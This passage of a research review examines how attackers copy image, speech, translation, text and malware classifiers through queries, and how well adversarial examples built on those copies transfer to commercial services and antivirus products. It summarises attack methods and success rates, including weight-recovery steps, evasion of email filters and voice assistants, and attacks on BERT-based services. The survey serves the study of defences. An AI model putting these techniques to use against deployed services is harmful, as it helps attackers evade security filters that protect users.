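Sharing the starting weights did not help unless the copy was also trained on the images in the same order. Even when both matched, tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic made copies disagree with the target on about a quarter of the adversarial examples. These figures are only indirect evidence about attacks. The researchers built the examples on the target and tried them on the copies, the reverse of what an attacker does, and they counted matching labels rather than successful attacks.

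Training on a target's answers makes the copy match the target's outputs on the images the attacker sent, but transfer depends on how those outputs change around each image. Training the copy to match the target's gradients as well, which measure that change, should help. In a preliminary experiment, Jagielski and colleagues did this and raised fidelity on a small dataset from 95% to 96.5%. Ordinary services do not return gradients, so this option is mostly theoretical.

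### Copies that behave exactly like the target

If a copy computes the same function as the target, their gradients are identical, so the cosine between them is 1 and every attack on the copy should also work on the target. Jagielski and colleagues confirmed this on the small networks whose weights they recovered from raw outputs.

Their method relies on the shape of these networks. Each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. Along a straight line through the space of possible images, the network's output is therefore a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The researchers:

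1. find the bends by querying points along such a line;
2. measure how the slope changes at each bend in every input direction, which gives the relative sizes of the weights going into that unit;
3. use further queries to settle the signs of these weights;
4. solve for the output layer with ordinary linear algebra.

About one slope estimate in 10,000 is wrong, and a single bad weight can distort the whole copy. To repair the copy, the researchers kept the recovered first layer, added a small correction to it and trained the rest of the copy on the target's answers. In the worst case, this raised a copy's agreement with its target from 80% to 99.75%.

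They then built adversarial examples on the repaired copies with a 20-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The transfer rate was 100% for every network size, from 50,000 to 400,000 parameters. The largest copy for handwritten digits agreed with its target on 99.31% of test images, and the few remaining errors did not stop the attacks from transferring.

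The conditions are far from those of a commercial image service. The targets had one hidden layer and returned raw scores with 64-bit precision, and extraction took between about 600,000 and 4.8 million queries. Adding noise to the scores, withholding some of them or returning only labels defeats the method. In deeper networks the bends from different layers mix, and small errors in the first layer grow in later ones. The 100% figure is therefore the best case for an attacker, and the result does not show how fast transfer falls as a copy becomes less exact.

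### Why a less accurate surrogate can work better

When a surrogate only approximates the target, training it longer can make its attacks transfer less often. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a surrogate on the labelled photographs of CIFAR-10 and tried its adversarial examples on ten other models. The attacks succeeded 56.06% of the time when they trained the surrogate to the end, and 70.16% when they stopped after about a third of the training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, stopping early raised the success rate only slightly, from 17.81% to 19.97%.

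The researchers trace the effect to *sharpness*, which measures how much a model's training loss rises when its weights change slightly. Transfer peaked just after training switched to smaller steps. Sharpness dropped at the same time, then rose gradually as transfer declined. When the researchers moved the switch to other points in training, the peak moved with it. They describe late training as a slide into deep, narrow holes, where the model's way of telling classes apart becomes too specific to carry over.

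This suggested training the surrogate to avoid sharp solutions. Gubri and colleagues did so with an existing method that minimises the worst loss in a neighbourhood around the current weights, but they used an unusually large neighbourhood. The attack success rate rose to 85.50% on CIFAR-10 and 48.75% on ImageNet. When a smaller network was trained this way on ImageNet, attacks prepared on it transferred better than after standard training, even though its accuracy was lower (67.89% compared with 69.84%).

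Mild adversarial training has a similar effect. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested networks of one design that earlier researchers had hardened against alterations of different lengths. They used each network to alter 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that other models would return a chosen wrong class. The table gives the success rates of their strongest attack. Xception and VGG16 are convolutional networks like the surrogate. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and CLIP learned from captioned images instead of ImageNet's labels.

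| Alteration length used in hardening | Xception | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A little hardening almost doubled success against VGG16 and made attacks on transformers feasible, but more hardening reduced success against the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports a large gain from hardening for targeted attacks but only a slight one for attacks that accept any wrong class.

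*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains the rise and fall in transfer success as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but makes its gradients less aligned with those of ordinary models. Light adversarial training achieves most of the gain in smoothness and reduces alignment only slightly. With heavier training, smoothness levels off while alignment keeps falling. Smoothness and alignment are closely related to the variability and alignment that Demontis and colleagues describe.

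Springer and colleagues found that success against heavily hardened targets kept rising as the surrogate itself became more robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that hardened classifiers are sensitive to similar alterations even when their architectures differ, so a simple gradient attack transfers among them about as well as one designed for transfer. In those tests, attacks transferred poorly between hardened and ordinary models, unlike attacks prepared on lightly hardened surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* compares 36 architectures and also finds that hardened surrogates produce more transferable examples than ordinary ones. A developer who publishes a hardened model may therefore be giving attackers a better surrogate.

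None of these gains requires queries to the target. Gubri et al. and Springer et al. used independent surrogates, and some of their improvements are larger than the advantage that the copies in the previous section had over an independent surrogate. A copier could train the same way, but these experiments do not show whether the gains would add to those from copying.

### Conferrable examples and inherited errors

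Researchers can test more directly what copying contributes by looking for adversarial examples that work on copies of a model but not on independent models for the same task. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, call such examples *conferrable* and wanted to use them to help companies recognise stolen models. If a suspect model makes the same odd mistakes as the original on a secret set of images, it is probably a copy.

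They score an altered image *x* for a wrong class *t* by multiplying two shares:

conferrability = (share of copies that answer *t*) × (1 − share of independent models that answer *t*)

The score is 1 if every copy makes the mistake and no independent model does. To find images with high scores, the researchers trained 18 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier on the classifier's outputs and 18 independent models on the true labels. They then searched for alterations that fooled the original and the copies but not the independent models, and tested the altered images on new copies and new independent models.

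| Maximum alteration | Copies that made the chosen mistake | Independent models that made it | Conferrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

Copies inherit particular errors from their originals, and Lukas and colleagues found that this also holds when the copy has a different architecture. This happens because a copy is trained on the original's answers, including the wrong ones, while an independent model is trained on the correct labels. Mixing true labels into the copy's training data weakened this effect. Copies trained on images from a different collection were 2.16 percentage points less accurate than those trained on CIFAR-10 images, but repeated more of the original's mistakes.

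The separation is only partial, because independent models still made the chosen mistake at least 40% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues suggest that many of the mistakes are natural, such as taking a cat for a dog, and that models trained on the same data share weaknesses even when neither is a copy. With larger alterations, three quarters of the mistakes also appeared in independent models, so copying seems to give an attacker the greatest advantage when the alteration has to stay small.

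The figures probably overstate the advantage in an ordinary attack, because the researchers selected the examples for the same difference they measured. An earlier fingerprinting method, IPGuard, uses images close to the original's decision boundary without selecting for that difference. When Lukas and colleagues tested its images, 17.61% worked on copies and 16.29% on independent models, so copying made almost no difference. The researchers also tested whether examples made on the original worked on the copies, whereas an attacker needs examples made on a copy to work on the original.

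Adversarial training largely removed what the copies had inherited from the original. Copies adversarially trained from scratch made only 15% of the chosen mistakes when the alteration was limited to 0.025. An attacker who adversarially trains a copy to make its attacks transfer better may therefore lose some of what the copy had learned about that particular target.

### Weaknesses that come from the data

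Independent models have a large share of their mistakes in common, which copying can't explain. The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose work Gubri and colleagues and Springer and colleagues both build on. It is based on *features*, the patterns in an input that a model uses to tell classes apart. A feature is *robust* if it still predicts the right class after any small alteration of the input. A *non-robust* feature predicts the class well on ordinary images, but a small alteration can make it predict the wrong one. An example could be a faint texture that occurs in most photographs of cats. A model trained for accuracy will tend to use the texture, and so will other models trained on similar photographs. An attacker who finds the texture through one model can therefore use it against the others.

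Springer and colleagues use this idea to explain their own results. They argue that each ordinary network relies on its own mixture of non-robust features, which only partly overlaps with other networks' mixtures. A slightly hardened network drops the most fragile features and keeps those that overlap with the features of every other network they tested. A heavily hardened network drops so many non-robust features that attacks prepared on it no longer alter the features ordinary targets rely on.

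Other researchers had used a similar argument for early stopping. They supposed that attacks from a half-trained surrogate transfer better because networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues tested this with versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had altered to contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. If the argument were right, attacks from a surrogate trained on the non-robust version should transfer better with further training. Instead, transfer from the surrogates trained on each version peaked and declined at about the same times. This counts against the explanation based on the order of learning. It does not refute the broader claim that models share features, and attacks from the surrogate trained on non-robust features did transfer to ordinary models.

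Shared features and aligned gradients are compatible, since two models that rely on the same texture will both have gradients that point towards it. The real disagreement is over where the alignment comes from, and it leads to different predictions about copying:

- If alignment comes mostly from the data, an attacker who has similar data gains little from copying. Copying pays only for someone who lacks the data or the labels, and limiting queries does little to stop the others.
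- If alignment comes mostly from errors peculiar to the target, a copy has an advantage that no independent surrogate can match. The advantage should be largest for small alterations and for targets trained on unusual data.

Under the gradient formula, raising the cosine between the two models' gradients from, say, 0.25 to 0.5 would halve the change an attacker needs, whatever the cause of the increase. Demontis and colleagues measured this alignment only for independent surrogates, so their results cannot show how much copying raises it.

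On balance, the controlled experiments suggest that attacks transfer more because of the data the copy is trained on than because of what it learns from the target's answers. Simple surrogates trained on 1,180 digits and no answers from the target did well, and the independent surrogate of Zhou and colleagues, which had the target's own training data, beat copies trained only on labels. The conferrable examples show that copies also pick up errors specific to the target, at least when someone searches for them.

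Models can also share features because they were built from the same starting model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer between programs that recognise faked images depends strongly on which two detectors are involved. Success was strongly associated with shared pretraining, meaning both detectors started from the same general-purpose model. The study did not measure gradients, so the link to gradient alignment is an interpretation. The paper also cautions that a low success rate may be due to a poorly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.

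## Transfer rates against image, speech and translation services

Between 2016 and 2023, several research teams tested copying methods on models hosted by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller companies. In many of these tests, the researchers had created the target model themselves by uploading a public dataset, which the company's service used to train the model automatically. They had black-box access to the model but knew what data it was trained on, which an outside attacker would rarely know.

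### Handwritten digits at MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, which took 36 hours to return a classifier. They copied the classifier with their augmentation method, then used the copy to alter 10,000 test images in a single gradient step, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the altered images when the copy's training set started with 150 standard test images, and 78.72% when it started with 100 digits drawn on a trackpad. Doubling each set six times brought the queries to 9,600 and 6,400, respectively. Papernot and colleagues call these percentages transferability, but they are attack success rates, because they are calculated over all the altered images, including those that did not fool the copy. The classifier already misread about 5% of ordinary digits,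 so up to 5 percentage points of each rate may be unrelated to the attack.

A change of 0.3 per pixel is large, though Papernot and colleagues maintain that people can still read the digits. Attacks with smaller changes succeed much less often. On a digit classifier that they trained on their own machine, attacks prepared on one copy succeeded 85.22% of the time with a change of 0.5 but only 22.35% with a change of 0.25. As the change grew, MetaMind's classifier increasingly answered "4" or "8" whatever the digit was. The attack was good at producing errors, but an attacker who needed a particular wrong answer would probably have succeeded less often.

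Papernot and colleagues repeated the test on Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, with the same dataset and the same maximum change. As copies, they used a neural network and a logistic regression. With only 800 queries, attacks prepared on the logistic regressions succeeded 96.19% of the time on Amazon's model and 88.94% on Google's. Attacks prepared on the neural networks succeeded 87.44% and 84.50% of the time, and these rates rose to 96.78% and 97.17% with 6,400 queries.

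Copying probably contributed little to the Amazon figure. Amazon's documentation revealed that its service trained logistic regressions, and in the same researchers' laboratory tests, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between separately trained models of that type, with the same maximum change. An attacker with 10,000 labelled digits could therefore have expected to do almost as well on Amazon's model without sending it any queries in advance. Papernot and colleagues did not try such a surrogate on either service, so this estimate is extrapolated from the laboratory results. Copying did save the attacker the work of labelling, since the copy needed only 100 images to start with.

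Papernot and colleagues tested a simple defence on Google's service by adding adversarial examples to the training data and having Google train a new classifier. They then made a fresh copy of that classifier, and attacks prepared on the copy succeeded 94.2% of the time after three rounds of augmentation and 100% after six. They suspect that Google's model was too simple to learn to resist the attacks, but could not check because Google never disclosed what type of model it trained.

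*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's Prediction API is a different product from the Google Cloud Vision API. Customers use the Prediction API to train models on their own data, while Google trained Cloud Vision on its own large datasets and sells it ready to use. Success against a digit classifier that Google trained for the attacker through the Prediction API is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on Cloud Vision.

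### A test on Azure with an independent surrogate

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues attacked a digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure platform using both a copy of it and an independent surrogate, which Papernot and colleagues had not tried. The target was the example model from an Azure tutorial, which classified 91.93% of test digits correctly. The copy learned from generated images and the target's labels for them, using 20 million queries. The independent surrogate learned from the standard training set of handwritten digits.

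Their count is stricter than the earlier ones. For non-targeted attacks, they altered only images that the target had classified correctly, so the target's ordinary errors cannot inflate the result. For targeted attacks, they left out images that the target already put in the chosen class.

| Attack | Copy trained on labels | Independent surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| One step, any wrong class | 98.21% | 77.96% |
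| Many steps, any wrong class | 98.35% | 66.25% |
| One step, chosen class | 43.99% | 13.52% |
| Many steps, chosen class | 71.15% | 19.31% |

The alterations were about the same size for both surrogates. In the many-step, non-targeted attack, their average length was 4.72 for the copy and 4.81 for the independent surrogate. A length of 4.72 spread evenly over 784 pixels would change each pixel by about 0.17, assuming the usual scale from 0 to 1. Using the copy instead of the independent surrogate raised the success rate of that attack by 32 percentage points and that of the targeted version by almost 52, the largest advantage for copying in any commercial-platform test described here.

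The same researchers had found the opposite on a neural network they trained themselves, where the independent surrogate beat the copy trained on labels. The most likely explanation is that the Azure model was a different type of model. Zhou and colleagues call it too simple, and its accuracy is close to the 92.17% of Amazon's logistic regression. If it was also a linear model, then their independent surrogate, a network with five convolutional layers, was a poor match for it, while the copy could learn its simpler behaviour from its answers. An independent logistic regression might have done nearly as well as the copy, but they did not test one. The experiment shows that copying helps an attacker who would otherwise guess the wrong type of model, but not how much it helps one who guesses correctly.

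### Copies that the researchers did not use for an attack

Most tests on more realistic image services stop once the model has been copied. *CloudLeak* (Yu et al., 2020) copied six models on five companies' platforms. Four were trained for the study on public datasets. The other two, Face++'s emotion recogniser and Clarifai's offensive-image detector, were the companies' own products, with undisclosed training data.

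| Service | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | 76.05% | 77.93% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | 88.14% | 90.69% |
| Google, flowers | 2,550 | 88.14% | 89.22% |
| IBM, faces | 3,320 | 83.73% | 84.94% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | 70.76% | 72.10% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | 91.60% | 92.10% |

The queries cost between $1.00 and $7.65 per model for the two Microsoft models and the two companies' own products, so cost would not stop an attacker from making a copy. Yu and colleagues used the services' answers only as training labels and report no transfer rate for any service. They probably had the data to calculate one, because most of their queries were adversarial examples built on the current copy, and the service's answer to each would have shown whether it worked.

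In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed for fidelity instead of accuracy. Their attacker first collects unlabelled images and trains a network on them by *self-supervised learning*, which needs no labels. In one version, the network learns to recognise that two distorted versions of a picture show the same thing. The attacker queries the target only after this training, choosing the images on which the current copy's predictions are least certain.

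On Clarifai's detector of offensive images, this method reached 95.1% fidelity with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. The detector has only two answers, so guessing would give about 50%, and a copy trained on 1,080 randomly chosen images also reached about 50%. Services with more classes were much harder to copy. The best copy of a Microsoft flower classifier with 17 classes reached 50.00% fidelity after 1,500 queries, and the best copy of a Microsoft traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes reached 47.21% after 4,000.

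The traffic-sign result is hard to reconcile with that of Yu and colleagues, whose copy of a Microsoft model trained on the same public dataset was 76.05% accurate after about half as many queries. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which may explain much of the difference. Two teams copying nominally the same service can get very different copies.

### Familiar and unfamiliar query images

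Zhao and colleagues did measure how well attacks transfer, but on targets that they trained locally. They sent each target 2,000 queries, built adversarial examples on the copy with a single gradient step, and counted the share that the target misclassified. They compared two situations:

- **In-distribution:** the target had learned from CIFAR-10, and the attacker's images were the target's own training set.
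- **Out-of-distribution:** the target had learned from the labelled part of STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The attacker queried it with the unlabelled part, which Zhao and colleagues describe as coming from other classes.

| Maximum change per pixel | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 42.69% | 12.39% |
| 0.06 | 82.70% | 32.02% |
| 0.09 | 88.35% | 53.01% |
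| 0.15 | 89.66% | 75.16% |

The gap is widest at a change of 0.06, where it exceeds 50 percentage points, and shrinks to under 15 at 0.15. The two situations differ in dataset, and therefore in target, as well as in query images. These figures therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar query images making a copy less useful for subtle attacks, and how much from the STL-10 target being harder to fool.

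The copies' fidelity did not predict the gap in attack success. With a related pre-training method, the copies agreed with their targets on 76.40% of test images in-distribution and 74.48% out-of-distribution after 2,000 queries. But at a change of 0.06, attacks built with that method succeeded 82.64% of the time in-distribution and 32.81% out-of-distribution.

The attacker's preparation also mattered a good deal. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 queries and a change of 0.06, success ranged from 50.81% to 82.70% depending on the self-supervised method. Pre-training uses none of the target's answers, although here it also influenced which images the attacker sent. Zhao and colleagues did not test the pre-trained network as an independent surrogate, with labels from a source other than the target, so part of the 82.70% may come from good pre-training on the right images rather than from the target's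 answers.

### Translation, speech and text classification

An attacker can copy a translation service by sending it sentences and training a model on the translations it returns. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied three production systems this way in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. Their copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. They then used the copies' gradients to find inputs that made the production systems mistranslate, leave out content or produce vulgar words.

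Successful attacks are harder to count for translation than for image classification. A classifier's label is either correct or not, but a translation can be slightly worse, badly wrong or merely different, and the attacker has to define which of these counts as a success. Success rates for translation attacks therefore aren't directly comparable with those for image attacks.

*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) targeted speech recognition in Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana. The researchers wanted to produce audio that the device would recognise as a spoken command without a listener noticing one. They trained a rough local model of the target with about 1,500 queries. They then combined it with a more advanced open-source speech recogniser, unrelated to the target, because the two together predicted the target's behaviour better.

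For 98% of the commands, at least one recording worked. A command counts as a success even if only one of ten recordings works, which is a success rate of 10% per recording. The measure suits an attacker who can try several recordings in private and keep the best, but it would overstate the chances of someone with a single attempt. The method also combines a copy with an independent surrogate, so the 98% measures how well the two work together.

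*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) examines text classification services built on BERT, a public language model that companies adapt to tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The researchers adapted the target models themselves to stand in for commercial services. The paper reports that attacks built on copies transferred well to the targets, even when copy and target had different architectures. When a copy starts from the same public model as its target, some of the transfer may come from that common origin, as with the deepfake detectors in the previous section.

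### Why laboratory results may not hold for deployed vision services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao and colleagues, 2022) reports a large study of transfer attacks on major cloud vision platforms. The study concerns surrogates in general more than copies, and several of its findings contradict laboratory work. Simpler surrogates did not reliably produce better attacks, although Demontis and colleagues had found that they did for small classifiers of handwritten digits. No surrogate architecture was consistently the best. Mao and colleagues also conclude that the similarity of two models, which much of the reasoning about transfer relies on, is not well defined in these conditions.

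Several differences between the two settings could produce such contradictions, including the training data. A laboratory target usually learns from a public dataset that the attacker also has, whereas a company's ready-made recogniser learns from private data. If shared data cause much of the transfer, as the controlled experiments suggest, laboratory tests will tend to overstate how often attacks transfer to commercial services.

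The copied model and the commercial service may also use different classes. Two models that recognise handwritten digits have the same ten classes, but a commercial image recogniser has its own list of labels and may return several for one photograph. If it labels an altered picture of a dog "mammal, pet, wolf", the researcher has to decide whether the attack worked. Yu and colleagues did not test their copying method on services that return several labels, and they name this as a limitation.

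Deployed services can also resize or compress an image before the model receives it. This can erase part of a small alteration, and the attacker's surrogate does not apply the same processing unless the attacker guesses the steps. This matters less for the digit experiments, which used small images and large changes.

The table below gathers the image results. Success rates in different rows are not directly comparable, because the size of the change and the images counted vary.

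| Experiment | Queries | Size of change | Counted over | Success on target | Independent surrogate on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, MetaMind, 2016 | 6,400 | Up to 0.3 per pixel | 10,000 altered digits | 78.72% | Not tested |
| Papernot and colleagues, Amazon, 2016 | 800 | Up to 0.3 per pixel | 10,000 altered digits | 96.19% | Not tested |
| Papernot and colleagues, Google, 2016 | 800 | Up to 0.3 per pixel | 10,000 altered digits | 88.94% | Not tested |
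| Zhou and colleagues, Azure, 2020 | 20 million | Average length 4.72 | Digits the target had classified correctly | 98.35% | 66.25% |
| Yu and colleagues, five companies, 2020 | 1,500 to 3,320 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not reported | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues, Microsoft and Clarifai, 2023 | 960 to 4,000 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not reported | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues, local CIFAR-10 target, 2023 | 2,000 | Up to 0.06 per pixel | Altered images | 82.70% | Not tested |
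| Zhao and colleagues, local STL-10 target, 2023 | 2,000 | Up to 0.06 per pixel | Altered images | 32.02% | Not tested |

Where nobody tested an independent surrogate, a high transfer rate shows that the attack was feasible with that many queries, but not that the attacker needed the copy. Copying could account for almost all of the rate or none of it. Laboratory evidence suggests that it contributed little on Amazon's model. It contributed a lot on Azure, but the comparison was with an independent surrogate that was probably a poor match for the target.

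The table's four success rates against commercial platforms all come from classifiers of handwritten digits, a far easier task than most commercial services perform. The products have also changed, and by 2018 Google had replaced the Prediction API that Papernot and colleagues attacked. These experiments therefore don't show how often such attacks would succeed against commercial services today.

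## Copied email, phishing and malware classifiers

Attackers have a stronger motive to copy email filters and antivirus products than digit classifiers, because these products are built to stop them. But such products are harder to attack through a copy, especially when the input is a program instead of an image or a message.

### Filters that revealed more than a verdict

In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied the classifier in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter for company email. The filter added scores to each message's headers, technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, anyone who collected these scores could train a copy, study it, and write malicious emails that the real filter would score more favourably.

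The scores rated how suspicious each message was, while a recipient normally learns only whether it arrived. A copy trained on the scores could therefore learn how much particular words raised or lowered them. According to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, Pearce and Landers searched their copy for influential words and used what they found to get emails past the live system.

The vulnerability record lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected but doesn't describe the repair. Removing the scores from the headers would have cut off the data used to train the copy, though an attacker could still have learned something from which messages got through. Neither the record nor MITRE's account gives a success rate or a comparison with an independent surrogate. A classifier trained on a public spam collection might have identified some of the same words. The case therefore shows that attackers could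 copy a live filter, but not how much the copy helped.

Researchers could learn far more about Google's phishing filter, because part of it ran inside the Chrome browser on the user's computer. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, analysed that software and recovered the classification method, the features it used and 84.8% of its scoring rules. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, all of which got past the filter. Their analysis gave them close to white-box access without querying Google or training a copy.

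Antivirus products also run on the customer's computer, but they are harder to take apart. Researchers have mostly treated them as black boxes that label a file "malicious" or "benign". An attacker who installs a product and disconnects the computer from the internet can still query it many times without the vendor seeing.

### An altered program must still run

Changing a few bytes in a malicious program, unlike changing a few pixels in a photograph, may crash it or remove the function that made it harmful. The attack has then failed, even if the detector labels the file benign.

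In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), Kozák, Jureček and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 100 harmless Windows programs, made one type of change at a time to each using four published sets of tools, and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. They used harmless programs because malware sometimes behaves differently when it detects a sandbox. An altered program passed if it ran and its behaviour matched the original's on at least two of three measures.

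Between 4 and 100 of the 100 programs passed, depending on the tool and the type of change. Seven of the eleven earlier attacks that Kozák and colleagues list had no such practical check, so their evasion rates may include files that no longer worked. Kozák and colleagues' own test is also incomplete, because it covers only single changes, while their attack could make up to 50 changes to one file.

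Attackers face a further difficulty because many malware classifiers work from *features* that software computes from the file, such as its size or the number of parts it has. One widely used public set contains 2,381 features. An attacker can use the copy's gradient to change each pixel of an image, but with malware the gradient only shows how the features should change. The attacker still has to find an alteration to the file that produces those values, and Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, points out that one alteration may shift several features at once.

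*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) treats only 17 of the 2,381 features as changeable without damaging the file, and it lets the attacker raise their values but not lower them. A good copy therefore leads less reliably to a good attack, because its gradient could match the target's closely across all 2,381 features and still point the wrong way in the 17 that the attacker can use.

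### Few false alarms and several detectors

Antivirus vendors have to keep the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless files that a product flags, very low. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms. A classifier usually scores how suspicious a file looks, and the vendor sets the threshold above which the product raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through.

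An attacker who sees only verdicts has to reproduce the effect of this threshold without seeing the scores it is applied to. Even a copy that ranks files in almost the same order as the product will classify many borderline files differently if its own threshold is too high or too low.

A product's verdict may also come from several detectors. Some look for *signatures*, which are byte patterns known from earlier malware, and flag any file that contains one. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) examined four commercial products and found that some of their signatures were very simple. Vendors have added other methods, such as machine learning, checks against online databases and monitoring of programs as they run. The attacker sees only the verdict and usually can't tell which detector produced it.

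### Copying antivirus products with 4,000 queries

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) copied antivirus products and publicly available malware classifiers. They assumed that the attacker sees only a label for each file. They used fewer than 4,000 queries for the antivirus products.

They chose the queries by *active learning*, which uses the current copy to help select files from a large pool of real ones, favoring those whose labels would improve it most. Rigaki notes that creating valid new programs is much harder than creating new images, so the attacker needs a collection to choose from.

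One of the two new designs also trains on the true labels, since someone with a malware collection usually knows which files are malicious. The other starts from a model trained on a separate labelled collection and then learns from the target's outputs. Both therefore combine copying with training on true labels, which an independent surrogate would also use.

The best copies of both public classifiers and antivirus products agreed with their targets on up to 99% of files. For the public classifiers, this took less than 4% as many files as the original training set contained. The antivirus comparisons in Rigaki's thesis use copies whose thresholds were set for a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is lower than in many laboratory studies, but still high for a product that scans every file on a computer.

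Rigaki and Garcia then used their best copies to guide two existing programs that alter malware. Some of the altered files evaded the products, both with and without an internet connection, but fewer did than when the programs used the target's own answers throughout the search. Rigaki and Garcia still consider copies a good option, because searching with a real product takes a long time and is easy to detect when the product is online.

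Their results show that a few queries are enough to build a copy that agrees closely with an antivirus product and is somewhat useful in an attack. They do not show how much of that usefulness comes from the product's answers. An attacker could run the same search on a classifier trained only on true labels, and two other studies tested such surrogates.

### Public and independent surrogates

Kozák and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose alterations to malware files, rewarding it when an altered file evaded a public malware classifier built from decision trees. The classifier had not been trained using any antivirus product. They compared their program with an earlier one, which Rigaki and Garcia had also used, and with a method that picked changes at random. They tested the resulting files on a second public classifier, a neural network that takes a file's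 raw bytes as input, and on eight unnamed leading antivirus products.

| Method of choosing changes | Public classifier used in the search | Second public classifier | Eight antivirus products, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program by Kozák and colleagues | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| Earlier program | 76.12% | 60.10% | 2.61% |
| Random choice | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

The percentages exclude files that a detector had missed before they were altered. Both trained programs beat random choice on the public classifiers, but random choice did better on all eight products, with rates from 2.15% to 34.48%. Larger files don't explain this result, since random changes increased file size by 1.07% on average, compared with 3.57% for the program by Kozák and colleagues.

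Kozák and colleagues conclude that the public classifier was a poor substitute for the products. The trained programs had probably learned changes that exploited weaknesses specific to that classifier. Random choice also depended partly on the classifier, because the method stopped altering a file once the classifier labelled it benign. The results are also limited because the researchers scanned the files through VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus engines, and an engine there may behave differently from the installed product.

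This experiment did not test a copy, so it does not contradict Rigaki and Garcia. But it shows that success on a surrogate can mislead an attacker. An attacker who relied on the 76.12% figure would have chosen the earlier program over random changes and evaded the products less often.

Transfer can also fail between two laboratory classifiers that have much in common. In *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery*, Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as the target and a decision tree as an independent surrogate, and the attacker never saw the target's outputs. Both models were fairly accurate, used the same features, and were trained on files from separate parts of one public collection.

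The search found changes that fooled the surrogate for 52.18% of the malware, and 8.78% of those altered files also fooled the target, so the attack succeeded on about 4.6% of all the malware. Random changes had an evasion rate of 5.26%. Boutsikas and colleagues describe their search as slightly better than random, but they compare 5.26% with 8.78%, which is a share of only the files that fooled the surrogate. If the 5.26% is a share of all the malware, random changes did slightly better than the search. The researchers also assumed that the altered files would still work and left testing this for later.

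Using a decision tree may partly explain the low transfer rate. In the digit experiments by Papernot and colleagues, examples built on a decision tree were also the least successful against a neural network. A copy trained on the target's answers might have done better, but the attacker in this scenario had no access to them.

### Copies that agree with a product but mislead the attacker

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on copies. Using 241,070 Windows programs, the study trained a separate copy of each of eleven antivirus products. On unaltered files, the copies agreed with the products 97.43% of the time on average. Two verdict-only designs by Rigaki and Garcia reached about 94.5% when retrained on the same files, so their earlier result of 99% is better read as a best case than as typical.

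Even these averages need a baseline. The products labelled 91.46% of the test files correctly, so a surrogate that labelled every file correctly would agree with them 91.46% of the time without querying them. Only a copy can learn how the products behave on the files they mislabel.

Yang and colleagues then used their copies to guide attacks. Two general-purpose programs altered malware until the copy labelled it benign, and the researchers scanned the results with the real products. Each copy had also learned to predict which small parts of a file the product's verdict depended on, and a third attack used these predictions.

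| What the attack used | Average evasion across eleven products |
|---|---|
| The copy's verdict, first program | 9.43% |
| The copy's verdict, second program | 20.87% |
| The copy's prediction of the deciding parts | 83.78% |

All three attacks used the same copies, which had 97.43% agreement, so differences in agreement can't be the reason one attack succeeded nine times as often as another.
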